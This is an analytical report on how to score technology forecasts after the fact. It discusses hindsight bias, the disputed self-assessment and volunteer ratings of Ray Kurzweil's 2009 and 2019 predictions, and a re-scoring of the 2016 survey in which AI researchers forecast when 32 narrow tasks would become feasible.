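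The register lists the other two replications as failures. In one, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues registered their plan in advance and repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians. They found no significant difference, though pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of d = 0.12. The other, Pinto (2024), also looked at depressive symptoms and reports its result in nearly the same words, so the two may share data. On balance the bias seems real, but its size depends on the people and the materials.

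An effect of this size would hardly change anyone's verdict on whether people were hibernating in 2000. It matters more when an assessor judges how impressive a correct forecast was, because there is often no record to check that judgment against.

### Where the distortions enter a score

A skill score needs a probability, an outcome and a baseline. Knowing how things turned out can distort all three.

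When a forecast comes true, the event looks more likely in hindsight than it did beforehand. The assessor then sets the baseline too high, as in the example above, and the success looks trivial. Fischhoff found that learning an outcome raised its perceived odds by a larger factor when it had seemed unlikely, so bold forecasts stand to lose the most credit.

When a forecast fails, the event can look as if it never had a chance. In Fischhoff's first experiment, people who had read an outcome gave the other outcomes a probability of zero 11.5% of the time, compared with 8.0% for people who hadn't. A forecaster who gave one of those outcomes 40% then looks foolish. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, gives a severe example from the Italian city of L'Aquila, where an earthquake killed about 300 people. A court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official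 to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. Bernstein thinks the court overestimated what they could have known. (An appeal court later acquitted the scientists.)

These two effects make the forecaster look worse, but they don't change the Brier score if the probability is on record. Misremembering the forecast changes the probability, usually in the forecaster's favour. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical remembered probabilities for events that students believed had happened. On that line, someone who had said 30% would remember saying about 65%. If the event did happen, the real forecast has a Brier score of 0.49 and the remembered one 0.12.

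Vague wording also lets hindsight distort the outcome. A reader who knows what happened can look for the meaning that fits, much as Fischhoff's participants found the facts that fitted the ending they had read. This usually helps forecasters who score themselves, which is one reason to be careful with Ray Kurzweil's assessment of his own forecasts and the roboticist Rodney Brooks's later reinterpretations of his.

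### Outcome bias

Outcome bias means judging the quality of a decision by its result. In a 1988 paper, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to students and asked them to rate the thinking behind each choice. In one case, a surgeon chose an operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and probably lengthen his life, but that killed 8% of patients. Students rated the decision higher if the man lived than if he died, although they knew the risk in both cases. Most of those who were asked said the result shouldn't count.

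Hindsight bias can't fully explain this, because the students had the 8% in front of them. A person can remember correctly that a forecaster said 80%, agree that 80% was reasonable at the time, and still think less of the forecaster when the event doesn't happen.

The Brier score has a similar problem when there is only one forecast, since even the best possible forecast scores badly if the unlikely outcome happens. A single famous miss or hit is therefore weak evidence about a forecaster.

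### "Almost right" and other defences

For his 2005 book on political experts, Tetlock also recorded how they explained their failed forecasts. Some said that a condition the forecast depended on had never been met, or that an outside shock had upset it. Others said that only the timing was off, or that they were almost right. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power, for example, could point out that hardliners nearly took control in the August 1991 coup. Experts also said that politics is too unpredictable for one failure to count, that they had made the right mistake because overrating a threat was safer than underrating it, or that unlikely things sometimes happen.

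Some of these defences may be true, but Tetlock was suspicious because experts used them mostly when they had been wrong, and those who had been right seldom said they had almost been wrong.

That suggests that a forecaster who wants credit for being "almost right" should also accept less credit for narrow hits. Someone who predicted that a company would deliver a laundry-folding robot to homes before March 2026 was right by a few weeks at most. If that forecast gets full credit, it should get none if the robot arrives a few weeks late.

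"Only the timing was off" is a fair defence if the forecaster spread the probability over several dates beforehand. Suppose someone gives a capability a 40% chance by 2026 and 80% by 2031, and it arrives in 2029. The two forecasts score 0.16 and 0.04, which is respectable, and the forecaster can fairly say that a late arrival was always likely. Someone who gave only one forecast, 90% by 2026, scores 0.81. They may still have been right that the technology was feasible, but that is a separate claim and needs its own date. Without one, it can always be defended as mistimed, as Kahn and Wiener's forecast of human hibernation still could be.

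A failed condition excuses a missed forecast only if the written forecast included that condition. Even then, it is fair to annul the forecast, not to count it as correct. "Unlikely things sometimes happen" is a good excuse for someone who made twenty forecasts at 90% and missed two, but a poor one for someone who missed eight.

The "right mistake" defence can justify actions but not probability estimates. It can be sensible to prepare for a danger that has a 20% chance of happening, but that is no reason to put the chance at 60%.

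### Can the shift be rational?

Fischhoff accepted that learning an outcome can justify some change of mind. He and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Four balls are drawn, each returned before the next draw, and two are red and two are blue, so the chance that the next ball is blue seems to be 50%. If it is blue, one should then think that blue had been somewhat more likely than 50%. If every mix was equally plausible to begin with, the new estimate is 4/7, or about 57%.

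The philosopher Kevin Dorst makes the more surprising claim that, after an event happens, people can be rational to raise their estimate of how likely *they themselves* had thought it was, and not only of how likely it really was. He notes that people are often unsure of their own earlier opinions. If someone also believes that their opinions tend to be right, then learning that the event happened gives them evidence that they had leaned towards expecting it.

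Suppose someone can't tell whether they would have said 30% or 70%, and considers the two equally likely. Their best estimate of what they would have said is 50%. If they also think they are well calibrated, then once the event has happened, there is a 70% chance that they would have said 70%. Their new estimate is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%.

More generally, if P is the earlier probability and e is the event, a person who trusts their own calibration should estimate

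E(P | e) = E(P²) / E(P) = E(P) + Var(P) / E(P).

The last term is the shift. Var(P) measures how unsure the person is of their earlier opinion, so the shift is zero for someone who knows exactly what they thought.

The formula can produce shifts as large as Fischhoff's. In his second experiment, the average probability without knowledge of the outcome was about 25%, and the average rise was 9.2 points. Someone who thinks they were equally likely to have said 10% or 40% should shift by 9 points. A person could reasonably be that unsure after reading 150 words about an unfamiliar war. The participants may not have reasoned this way, but the size of the shift alone can't prove them irrational.

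One reader of Dorst's essay objected that "what did you predict?" has a correct answer, which is whatever the person said at the time. The reader argued that an answer that uses later events will nearly always be too favourable to the forecaster, even if each step was reasonable. Dorst replied that this assumes people know their earlier opinion exactly. If they don't, their first guess at it may also be wrong, and revising that guess in light of later events can bring it closer to the truth.

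Brier scores support both Dorst's claim that the shift improves the estimate of what the person thought and the objector's claim that it still overrates the forecaster. If the event happens, the real forecasts of the person who had said either 30% or 70% would score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. The rational reconstruction of 58% scores 0.18, which is too flattering. If the person refuses to shift and reports 50%, the score is 0.25, which is too harsh.

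The students' reasoning in the Nixon study is harder to defend this way. People who reconstruct their forecasts rationally should sometimes guess too high and sometimes too low, and the errors should roughly cancel out. But three-quarters of the students guessed mostly too high for events they thought had happened. They could still have been reasoning correctly from an inflated opinion of their own accuracy, but that opinion would itself be a bias.

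### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias does very little to reduce it. Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight bias* (2007) describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), based on a real legal case. Participants judged whether a city was negligent for not hiring someone to watch a drawbridge, which could get blocked and cause a flood. Among people who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought precautions were unnecessary. Among those who also knew that a flood had followed, 57% called the city negligent. A third group knew about the flood but was told to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% still called the city negligent. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warnings have no discernible effect.

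Thinking about how things could have gone differently is more promising. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, report that the bias can shrink when people consider other explanations of what happened. Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues note that several researchers have neutralised the bias by prompting people to consider other outcomes, and ask whether people can learn to do this without the prompt. Before rating how obvious a capability's arrival was, an assessor could write down two or three reasons why it might not have arrived.

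Guilbault and colleagues found less encouraging results. Studies that tried to reduce the bias did not have smaller effects than other studies. The comparison is between studies that may have used different materials, and it may combine useless warnings with better methods. Still, relying on a mental exercise alone seems unwise. Training isn't a strong remedy either. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials of teaching people to resist cognitive biases in general, and found a small average benefit of 0.26 standard deviations.

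A written record replaces the memory instead of correcting it. In terms of Dorst's argument, it removes all uncertainty about the earlier opinion, so no shift is justified. Besides the probability, the record needs clear wording and a baseline from the same time.

What assessors read can also bias them. Meuer (2022) studied 40 Wikipedia articles and ran three experiments in which people wrote or edited articles, and reports that hindsight bias occurs in written work as well as in people's own judgments. The dissertation *I knew it all along* found that reading a distorted article can increase the reader's own bias. Someone scoring a 2016 forecast about household robots will probably begin with articles from 2026 that explain why the robots succeeded or failed. Fischhoff thinks reconstructing how things looked at the time might help, and articles and surveys from 2016 are a better starting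 point for that.

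## Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019 under different assessors

Assessors can disagree widely about a forecaster's score even when the forecasts are in writing. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made detailed forecasts for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He has put the success rate of the 2009 forecasts as high as 94%, while one group of volunteers put it at 30%.

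Kurzweil scored himself twice in 2010. In January he responded to Michael Anissimov, a blogger who had listed seven forecasts that seemed wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), a critique by the science journalist John Rennie, Kurzweil said the book made 108 predictions for 2009. He rated 89 entirely correct, 13 "essentially correct" (meaning that they would come true within a few years), three partially correct, two about ten years off and one wrong.

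By October the total had grown to 147 predictions for 2009 from the same book. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) rated 115 of them correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 127 of the 147, or 86%, the figure his admirers usually quote.

He also complained that critics pick out the misses and ignore the rest. That is a fair objection to Anissimov's seven examples, which reveal little about the other hundred or so forecasts, and scoring every forecast would answer it.

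### Armstrong's volunteers

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong first assessed ten randomly chosen forecasts from Kurzweil's set for 2009. He judged five true to some extent and four false, and could not classify one. A reader who rated the same ten put the success rate at 10–20%. Armstrong would call a forecast "weakly true" if most of it held up, whereas the reader required every part to be right.

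For the full study in *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the 2009 forecasts into 172 statements and recruited volunteers, mainly from the online forum LessWrong and a futurology forum on Reddit. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each received the statements in a different random order and worked down from the top, so people who stopped early had still rated a random sample. One volunteer rated all 172 statements, and together the nine gave 531 ratings on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false.

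Armstrong's instructions were partly meant to keep hindsight out:

- Assessors had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood by words such as "routinely", and whether someone who believed the forecast then could have profited from it.
- An ambiguous statement got no benefit of the doubt.
- A trivial statement got no penalty, so "Computers will get faster" counted as true.
- Assessors had to judge each statement by itself, using its neighbours only as context.
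- A statement could come true as late as 2011, because Armstrong thought Kurzweil had forced many of his forecasts into a ten-year format.

Malo Bourgon ran a parallel assessment on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works. These volunteers chose which statements to rate, and their instructions didn't include the rule to judge each statement by itself. They made 204 ratings, covering all but one statement.

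| Assessor | Items | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |

The different labels don't explain the gap between Kurzweil's score for himself and the volunteers' score. If "partially correct" means the same as "weakly true", Kurzweil's score rises to 98%. Strictness about dates doesn't explain the gap either, since Armstrong allowed two extra years.

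The Youtopia result may be lower partly because of the missing rule. A volunteer who sees that the main claim of a passage failed may also mark down a harmless sentence next to it. But most statements got only one Youtopia rating, so a few harsh volunteers could also have lowered the result.

Self-scoring probably explains some of Kurzweil's high figures, because he decided what his own wording had meant. *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, a blog post by another forecaster, calls his count essentially sound and reports a similar result for its author's own forecasts from the 1990s, with 66% correct and 22% essentially correct, but that author was also interpreting his or her own wording.

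Volunteers can get the facts wrong, though. One of Armstrong's first ten forecasts was about palm-sized machines that read print aloud to blind people. The strict reader tentatively marked it false because he knew of no cheap handheld device that could reliably read signs. Kurzweil's company had released a phone-based reader in 2008 that Kurzweil says did exactly this. One commenter on Armstrong's results proposed showing assessors Kurzweil's evidence and seeing how many of their verdicts changed. This would be useful because Kurzweil knew far more about new products than most of his assessors did. He may also have thought the products were more widespread than they were.

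Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". He argued that even 30% accuracy was much better than chance, because the forecasts were more specific than a simple yes or no. When readers asked how to calculate the chance rate, nobody had a decent method. One reader, who had read the book in high school when it came out, remembered marking the predictions he agreed with and promised to look for his copy. One teenager's notes would be a weak baseline, but they would date from the book's publication.

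### Splitting compound claims

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. This appeared as two statements on Armstrong's list. One of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true, but later wondered whether the second should count. The forecast failed as a single claim but scored 50% when split in two, and the half that came true required no progress. Another commenter replied that a sentence of the form "A, though B" asserts both A and B, so both should count. That is logically correct, but the second statement adds hardly any information to the first.

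Speech recognition is a similar case. Kurzweil forecast that by 2009 dictation software would produce the majority of text, that people would still use keyboards, and that the software would be far more accurate than human transcribers had been. Kurzweil rates this "partially correct", although he concedes that the software did not produce the majority of text. The strict reader called it false, because people still typed most text and careful human transcribers were still more accurate. An assessor who accepted the strict reader's facts but scored the three claims separately would give the forecast one point out of three, because people still used keyboards.

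Splitting a forecast also allows credit for a good prediction that was joined to a bad one. Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use. Neural networks are the basis of nearly all modern AI, but genetic algorithms, which improve a solution by imitating natural selection, did not become nearly as important. The blogger Dan Luu marked the forecast wrong and drew attention to the word "and". Scoring the two parts separately would give Kurzweil credit for the neural network prediction, which a commenter on Armstrong's results observed in 2020 that most people would have dismissed in 1999.

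Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also lower the forecaster's score. If three statements only make sense when a fourth is true, and the fourth is false, one mistake counts four times, whereas Kurzweil might have counted the whole block as one miss. So it isn't clear whether Armstrong's finer division raised or lowered the overall score. The accuracy rate Kurzweil gave himself fell between January and October as his number of items rose from 108 to 147, but he may also have changed his mind about some of them.

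### "Common" and "exists"

Many of the disputes are about how widespread a technology had to be. Kurzweil forecast that by 2009 translating telephones, which let one person speak English while a friend hears Japanese, would be "commonly used for many language pairs" and a routine capability of a personal computer.

Kurzweil rates this "essentially correct". His main evidence is Jibbigo, an iPhone app that began translating speech between Spanish and English in October 2009 and added Japanese, Chinese and Iraqi Arabic in 2010. In the same document, he rates a nearly identical forecast "correct", citing the same app. That forecast was that hearing people would commonly use machines that translate speech in real time.

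The table shows how one might judge the parts of the telephone forecast on the evidence Kurzweil gives.

| Part of the forecast | End of 2009 | End of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| A phone can translate speech | True | True |
| It works for many language pairs | False | Debatable (a handful) |
| People commonly use it | Probably false | Debatable |
| It is routine on a personal computer | False | Debatable, if a smartphone counts as one |

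An assessor who requires every part to be true by the end of 2009 must call the forecast false. One who scores the parts separately gives it one point out of four. One who allows a year's delay and reads "many" and "commonly" generously could count the whole forecast as true.

Kurzweil argues that "commonly used" doesn't mean ubiquitous, and mentions that Jibbigo became the top iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch there. He admits that people could dispute how commonly it was used. Topping an app chart is weak evidence of common use, particularly when few people owned a smartphone.

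Another forecast was that by 2009 personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, such as rings and earrings. IEEE Spectrum's critique says nobody would have disagreed if the sentence had stopped at sizes and shapes. Kurzweil rates all of it correct, citing music players worn on sleeves, computers in hearing aids, and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He is right that "personal computer" should include devices that shops don't sell under that name, such as smartphones, but carrying a phone in a jacket pocket doesn't make it embedded in the jacket.

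Kurzweil also forecast that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He calls this essentially correct because someone at a desk might have a phone, a camera, a headset, a laptop and a printer, some of which contain several processors. Rennie doubted that many people had a dozen such devices on them, or that most of the devices were networked together.

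One commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil used "common" and "typical" differently from most people. The commenter called something "common" if seeing it was unsurprising and "typical" if its absence was surprising. Kurzweil seemed to call things "typical" when seeing them was merely unsurprising, and "common" when anyone could buy one, whatever the price.

Some of Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to defend when read literally. He wrote that computer displays built into eyeglasses "are also used", with a tiny laser projecting images onto the retina. His defence, which is reasonable, names products on sale and a US Army brigade that used such displays, and points out that he never predicted they would be common. Luu objects that pilots already wore head-mounted displays in 1999, so if limited use is enough, a large part of the forecast was true when Kurzweil made it. It could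 still count as true under Armstrong's rules, which did not penalise trivial forecasts.

### The forecasts for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's forecasts for 2019, split into 105 statements. Thirty-four volunteers returned ratings, and 24 of them rated every statement. Slashdot reported the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecidable, 15% weakly false and 52% false, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

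These results are much worse than those for 2009, when 42% of ratings were true or weakly true, but the rules had changed. The first volunteers could count anything that came true within two years of the deadline, while the second group judged only whether a statement was true in 2019. This grace period could explain the whole difference only if the equivalent of about 19 more statements would have come true with two more years.

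The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, and everyone who assessed those rated them false. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images, and another was that a simulated environment of touch would be widely available and "fully convincing". All five depended on virtual reality maturing much faster than it did, so one mistaken expectation produced at least five misses. The highest-rated statement was that a human underclass would still be an issue. The next was that privacy would remain a major political issue despite near-unbreakable encryption. Armstrong considered that prediction far from trivial to make in 1999.

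The percentages are shares of all 3,078 ratings, not of the 105 statements. *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores* lists the average and spread for each statement. Luu calculated from the ratings that only 3 of the 105 statements had an average that rounds to "true", and he considers the 12% meaningless as a measure of accuracy. The 2019 forecasts were unsuccessful by either method, but averaging also lowers the false share from 52% to about 30%, because it moves disputed statements towards the middle of the scale.

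Luu's own figure for Kurzweil, 7%, comes from a different list, Wikipedia's bulleted summary of Kurzweil's predictions, which covers several books and dates from 1985 to 2019. He used it because Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited it in support of the 86%. Luu rated 59 predictions and counted 4 as correct, or 7 of 62 with some debatable ones added. He read them strictly and scored them alone. The items, horizons and rules all differ from Armstrong's, so the 7% isn't directly comparable with the 24% or the 42%.

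### Arriving late

Kurzweil's best argument for the predictions that came true late is that he dated his forecasts by decade, and that his critics expected them to be decades or centuries late, if they came true at all, rather than a few years late.

Kurzweil's example is a $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software pioneer Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. If a computer failed in 2029 but passed in 2033, Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would win the money, but argues that his own view of the future would have been essentially correct.

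This argument is persuasive as a comparison between two people. If one expects a capability in 2029 and the other expects it centuries later, the first is closer if it arrives in 2033. The argument is less persuasive as a reason to change the score, because the two agreed in advance on 2029 and on elaborate rules for the test. The comparison also needs a critic who wrote down a date, and Kurzweil names no such person for most of the 1999 forecasts.

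Delay was a fairly small part of the dispute over 2009. Kurzweil rated only 12 of his 147 forecasts "essentially correct", the category that allowed for lateness, and without them his own count would still be 78%. Delay could matter more for 2019. The commenter who defended the forecast about neural networks also noted in 2020 that good speech recognition, and translation apps that worked in ordinary conversation, had arrived only in the previous few years. Those forecasts looked poor for most of the period and came true near the end.

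Some statements that were false in 2019 came true later. Kurzweil had forecast that most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would be remote. A reader pointed out that both became true in 2020 because of the pandemic. Another reader objected to giving credit for this, since Kurzweil had described normal conditions and schools were reacting to an emergency. The objection is right about schools, where most teaching has since returned to classrooms.

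A better case is the forecast that computers able to make their own art and music would emerge in all fields of the arts. Luu marked it wrong for 2019, though he said it might be technically true. Programs that generate pictures and songs on request have since become ordinary consumer products, and an assessor in 2026 would probably accept most of the forecast.

Forecasts for 2019 that came true later are still misses, and the original score should stay as it is. They can count in a separate tally of late arrivals, but that tally also needs a deadline. Without one, the score would rise almost automatically as the years pass because, as Armstrong noted, many of the forecasts would stay true once they came true.

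Assessors could count a forecast as correct if it came true within the window that Fye's team used for other technology forecasts, 30% of the horizon on either side of the date. For a 1999 forecast about 2019, that window runs from 2013 to 2025, which would include the art and music programs. Assessors could also test whether Kurzweil was consistently early. One reader gave a 15% chance that his 2019 forecasts would be mostly true in 2029, which would make him ten years early, and a 25% chance that they would be mostly true in 2039, which would mean everything took twice as long as he expected. Armstrong instead expected a mix of right, premature and wrong forecasts, with no consistent delay.

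How much lateness matters also depends on what the forecasts are for. Kurzweil says he began studying technological trends because most inventions fail through bad timing. IEEE Spectrum's critique applies this to his readers, arguing that a company that had built its products around widespread speech translation ten years earlier could have been in trouble.

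## The 2016 survey of AI researchers, ten years on

Kurzweil mostly gave dates without probabilities. In May and June 2016, 352 machine-learning researchers answered a survey that asked for both. It covered 32 narrow tasks, including folding laundry, winning at poker and composing a hit song, and its ten-year mark passed in mid-2026.

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 21% responded. Each respondent saw four of the tasks, picked at random, and each task got at least 24 answers. The paper presents the tasks due within the decade as a future test of individual experts. But an individual's score on four tasks would be mostly luck, so only the pooled forecasts are worth scoring.

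Many of the tasks are harder than their usual labels suggest. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a page by AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, gives their exact wording. The laundry robot has to fold as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing store. The StarCraft program has to beat the best players while working from a video of the screen. The Go program has to beat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played in their lives.

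The survey asked when each task would be "feasible". By AI Impacts' definition, a task is feasible once a lab with top-level resources could get it working within a year, whether or not any lab wants to. This was sensible, because researchers could forecast the technology without guessing what companies would choose to build. But it makes the forecasts awkward to assess, because a task can be feasible without anyone having done it. It also delays the assessment, since a task that was feasible in mid-2026 might not appear until mid-2027.

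### One survey, several forecasts

The survey used two versions of its questions. Some respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Logically, both describe the same belief, but the answers often differed a great deal. The table compares the median chance of a task being feasible within ten years.

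| Task | Respondents asked for years | Respondents asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Compose a US top-forty song | 50% | 27.5% |
| Beat the fastest people in a 5 km race | 50% | 30% |
| Do telephone banking as well as human staff | 90% | 40% |
| Fold laundry | 90% | 55% |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 50% | 57.5% |
| Imitate a particular singer's new song | 50% | 60% |

This is called a framing effect, and it can change a score considerably. If no robot could fold laundry to the required standard by 2026, the survey's 90% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81 and its 55% forecast has one of 0.30.

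AI Impacts says people consistently give later forecasts when the survey asks for probabilities rather than years. Levermore (2023), who scored the survey's forecasts, disagrees that the effect is consistent, and the full table of medians supports him. For fifteen tasks, the people who gave years put a 50% chance at exactly ten years. The people who gave probabilities put the ten-year chance below 50% for seven of those tasks, at 50% for five, and above 50% for three. The larger gaps between the two groups are among tasks that seemed close to being achieved, such as telephone banking.

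The framing of the question changed the overall forecast. When the median probabilities for all 32 tasks are added up, respondents who gave probabilities expected about 13 tasks to be feasible within ten years, while those who gave years expected about 18, based on linear interpolation between their answers. An assessor who found 15 tasks feasible in 2026 could therefore call the researchers too cautious or too optimistic, depending on which set of answers was used.

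The framing also helps explain why 28 of the 32 tasks have even odds or better within ten years in the table Levermore used, while Grace and colleagues put the number at 20. His table has only the answers given in years, and more than half of the 28 tasks are at exactly ten years, probably because people like round numbers. A small change of method can push such a task past ten years.

Grace and colleagues' method combined both kinds of answer. They fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and then averaged the curves. People who expected a task very late pull such an average later, whereas they would hardly affect a median. Eight tasks moved past ten years as a result:

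- beating the best Go players with human amounts of practice (17.6 years)
- working out the physical laws of a virtual world (14.8)
- playing a random computer game as well as a novice (12.4)
- the 5 km race (11.8)
- making a video of a scene from a new angle (11.6)
- the top-forty song (11.4)
- the imitation of a particular singer (10.8)
- explaining a program's moves in a game (10.2)

The forecast also depends on how the individual curves are combined. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reanalysed the 2016 answers by taking the median, across respondents, of the numbers that set each curve's shape. They chose this method because some evidence suggests it gives more accurate forecasts, and because extreme answers affect it less. It put even odds of outplaying professional testers at all Atari games in late 2033, whereas Grace and colleagues' method had put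 them in 2025. A DeepMind program reached the Atari benchmark in March 2020, so the forecast from the same answers was either five or nearly fourteen years too late, depending on the method.

There is no agreed way to choose between these methods. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates the effect of switching to medians as high, but reports very low confidence that the switch is an improvement. An assessor should choose the method before seeing the results, as with a baseline.

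### The scoring in 2023

In an early check, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the 2016 respondents had expected AI to do about four tasks by the start of 2022, with a 95% interval of one to seven. AI had done two by then: the Atari games and poker, where the program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019. That is fewer than expected, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Levermore did the fullest scoring, in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Because "feasible" allows a lab a year to do the work, he used the researchers' forecasts for five and a half years after the survey and checked whether anyone had publicly done each task by the time he was writing. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been done, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9.

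For each task, he mostly rounded down to the nearest probability the researchers had given. If a task had a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten, he used 10%. He rounded chances below 10% up to 10%. The calibration table below compares these probabilities with his verdicts.

| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Met by February 2023 | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
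| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The researchers' forecasts have a Brier score of 0.21, which Levermore considered fairly good. He compared it with the scores of simulated forecasts. The researchers would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Shuffling the dates at random among the tasks gave a score of 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas of AI would advance fastest.

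### Did the researchers know which task was which?

A simpler rival makes the result look worse. Suppose someone had given every task the same 28% chance, which is the researchers' own expected total, 9 out of 32, spread evenly. With 10 tasks met, that person would have scored

(10 × 0.72² + 22 × 0.28²) / 32 = 0.216.

Before rounding to two decimals, the researchers' score is 0.2125, so their skill score against this baseline is less than 0.02. By this measure, distinguishing nearer tasks from more distant ones, such as poker from the Putnam mathematics competition, barely improved the score across the 32 tasks.

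The baseline uses the researchers' view of the overall pace, so the comparison measures how well they told the tasks apart. Someone without that view could easily have done worse. Forecasting 10% for every task would have scored 0.26, and forecasting 50% for every task would have scored 0.25.

Levermore warns that his rounding penalises the researchers by making their forecasts more cautious than they were. The worry is reasonable, because his rounded probabilities add up to only 6.8 tasks. A forecast of 21% for every task, which gives that lower total, scores 0.225, and the researchers' skill against it is about 0.05.

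But removing the rounding doesn't improve the researchers' score. Drawing straight lines between their answers gives a probability for each task at five and a half years. Together, these probabilities imply that AI would achieve about nine tasks, in line with Levermore's estimate. Their Brier score is 0.216, the same as forecasting 28% for every task. Rounding hurt the researchers on tasks that AI achieved, such as writing simple Python code, where it cut a 24% chance to 10%, but helped them on tasks that AI didn't, such as the video game Angry Birds, where it cut an 80% chance to 50%.

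The score of 0.31 for shuffled dates is also less impressive than it looks, because it comes from a single shuffle. Averaged over every possible way of assigning the rounded probabilities to the tasks, the score would be about 0.27. About one shuffle in nine would do at least as well as the researchers did, so this is only weak evidence that they could tell near tasks from distant ones.

Levermore's finding about the overall pace holds up better. With the straight-line probabilities, the actual dates score 0.216. Moving them all 1.5 times later worsens the score to about 0.23, and moving them 1.5 times earlier worsens it to about 0.25. The researchers seem to have been roughly right about how many of these tasks AI would manage by 2023, but much worse at predicting which ones. Their accuracy on the number of tasks depends on the count of ten, which is open to dispute.

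### Disputes over the verdicts

Zhang and colleagues counted the Atari task as achieved in 2020, but Levermore marked it as not met in 2023. DeepMind's program had beaten the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 games, but the task covered "all" Atari games, and there are hundreds. Researchers had chosen most of the 57 more or less at random, so a program that plays them well could probably learn the others, and "feasible" requires only that. Zhang and colleagues' verdict therefore seems better.

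Changing that one verdict raises the researchers' Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.24. Giving every task the same 28% chance would then score 0.23, which is slightly better.

Readers challenged several other verdicts when Levermore published them. One thought that ChatGPT could already translate as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation, and was surprised that Levermore had counted writing a high-school history essay as not met. Levermore had asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they translated web pages better than AI did. For the essay, he had looked for one written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks, and found only a teacher who had rated two such essays below average. Early 2023 was a bad time to have to decide, because chatbots were improving every month. He later calculated that counting the essay as met would also raise the researchers' score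 to 0.24.

Another dispute was about the Python task, which describes a system "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. A reader argued that language models don't qualify, because their training data contains many copies of the sorting program. Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the system gets when someone sets it the task. His reading is the more natural one, but researchers in 2016 may well have been thinking of the harder version, in which the system has to discover the method.

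Readers persuaded him to change two verdicts. He stopped counting StarCraft as met after a reader pointed out that DeepMind's program had beaten 99.8% of players but could not reliably beat the best. He had counted the task of explaining a program's moves as not met, but changed his mind after ChatGPT explained its own Scrabble moves to him.

How much each dispute affects the score depends on the task's rounded probability. Changing a task from "not met" to "met" adds 0.025 to the score if that probability was 10%, and nothing if it was 50%. The long argument about StarCraft therefore did not affect the researchers' score, while a brief one about essays could eliminate their advantage over the flat forecast.

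### Twelve tasks in 2026

The next table covers twelve of the tasks up to October 2026. The middle columns give the median answers from the two framings. The verdicts are this report's own provisional judgements, based on widely reported results rather than a systematic search or a panel of assessors. A "not met" could still change by mid-2027 because the definition of "feasible" allows a year.

| Task | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within ten years | Verdict |
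|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% | Met |
| Outplay professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | 50% | Met |
| Write simple Python code | 10 | 50% | Met |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 7 | 25% | Met |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 7 | 50% | Met |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 35 | 5% | Met |
| Beat the fastest people in a 5 km race | 10 | 30% | Met |
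| Compose a US top-forty song | 10 | 27.5% | Disputed |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from a video of the screen | 5 | 70% | Disputed |
| Beat the best people at new Angry Birds levels | 4 | 90% | Disputed |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.5 | 55% | Not met |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 | 57.5% | Not met |

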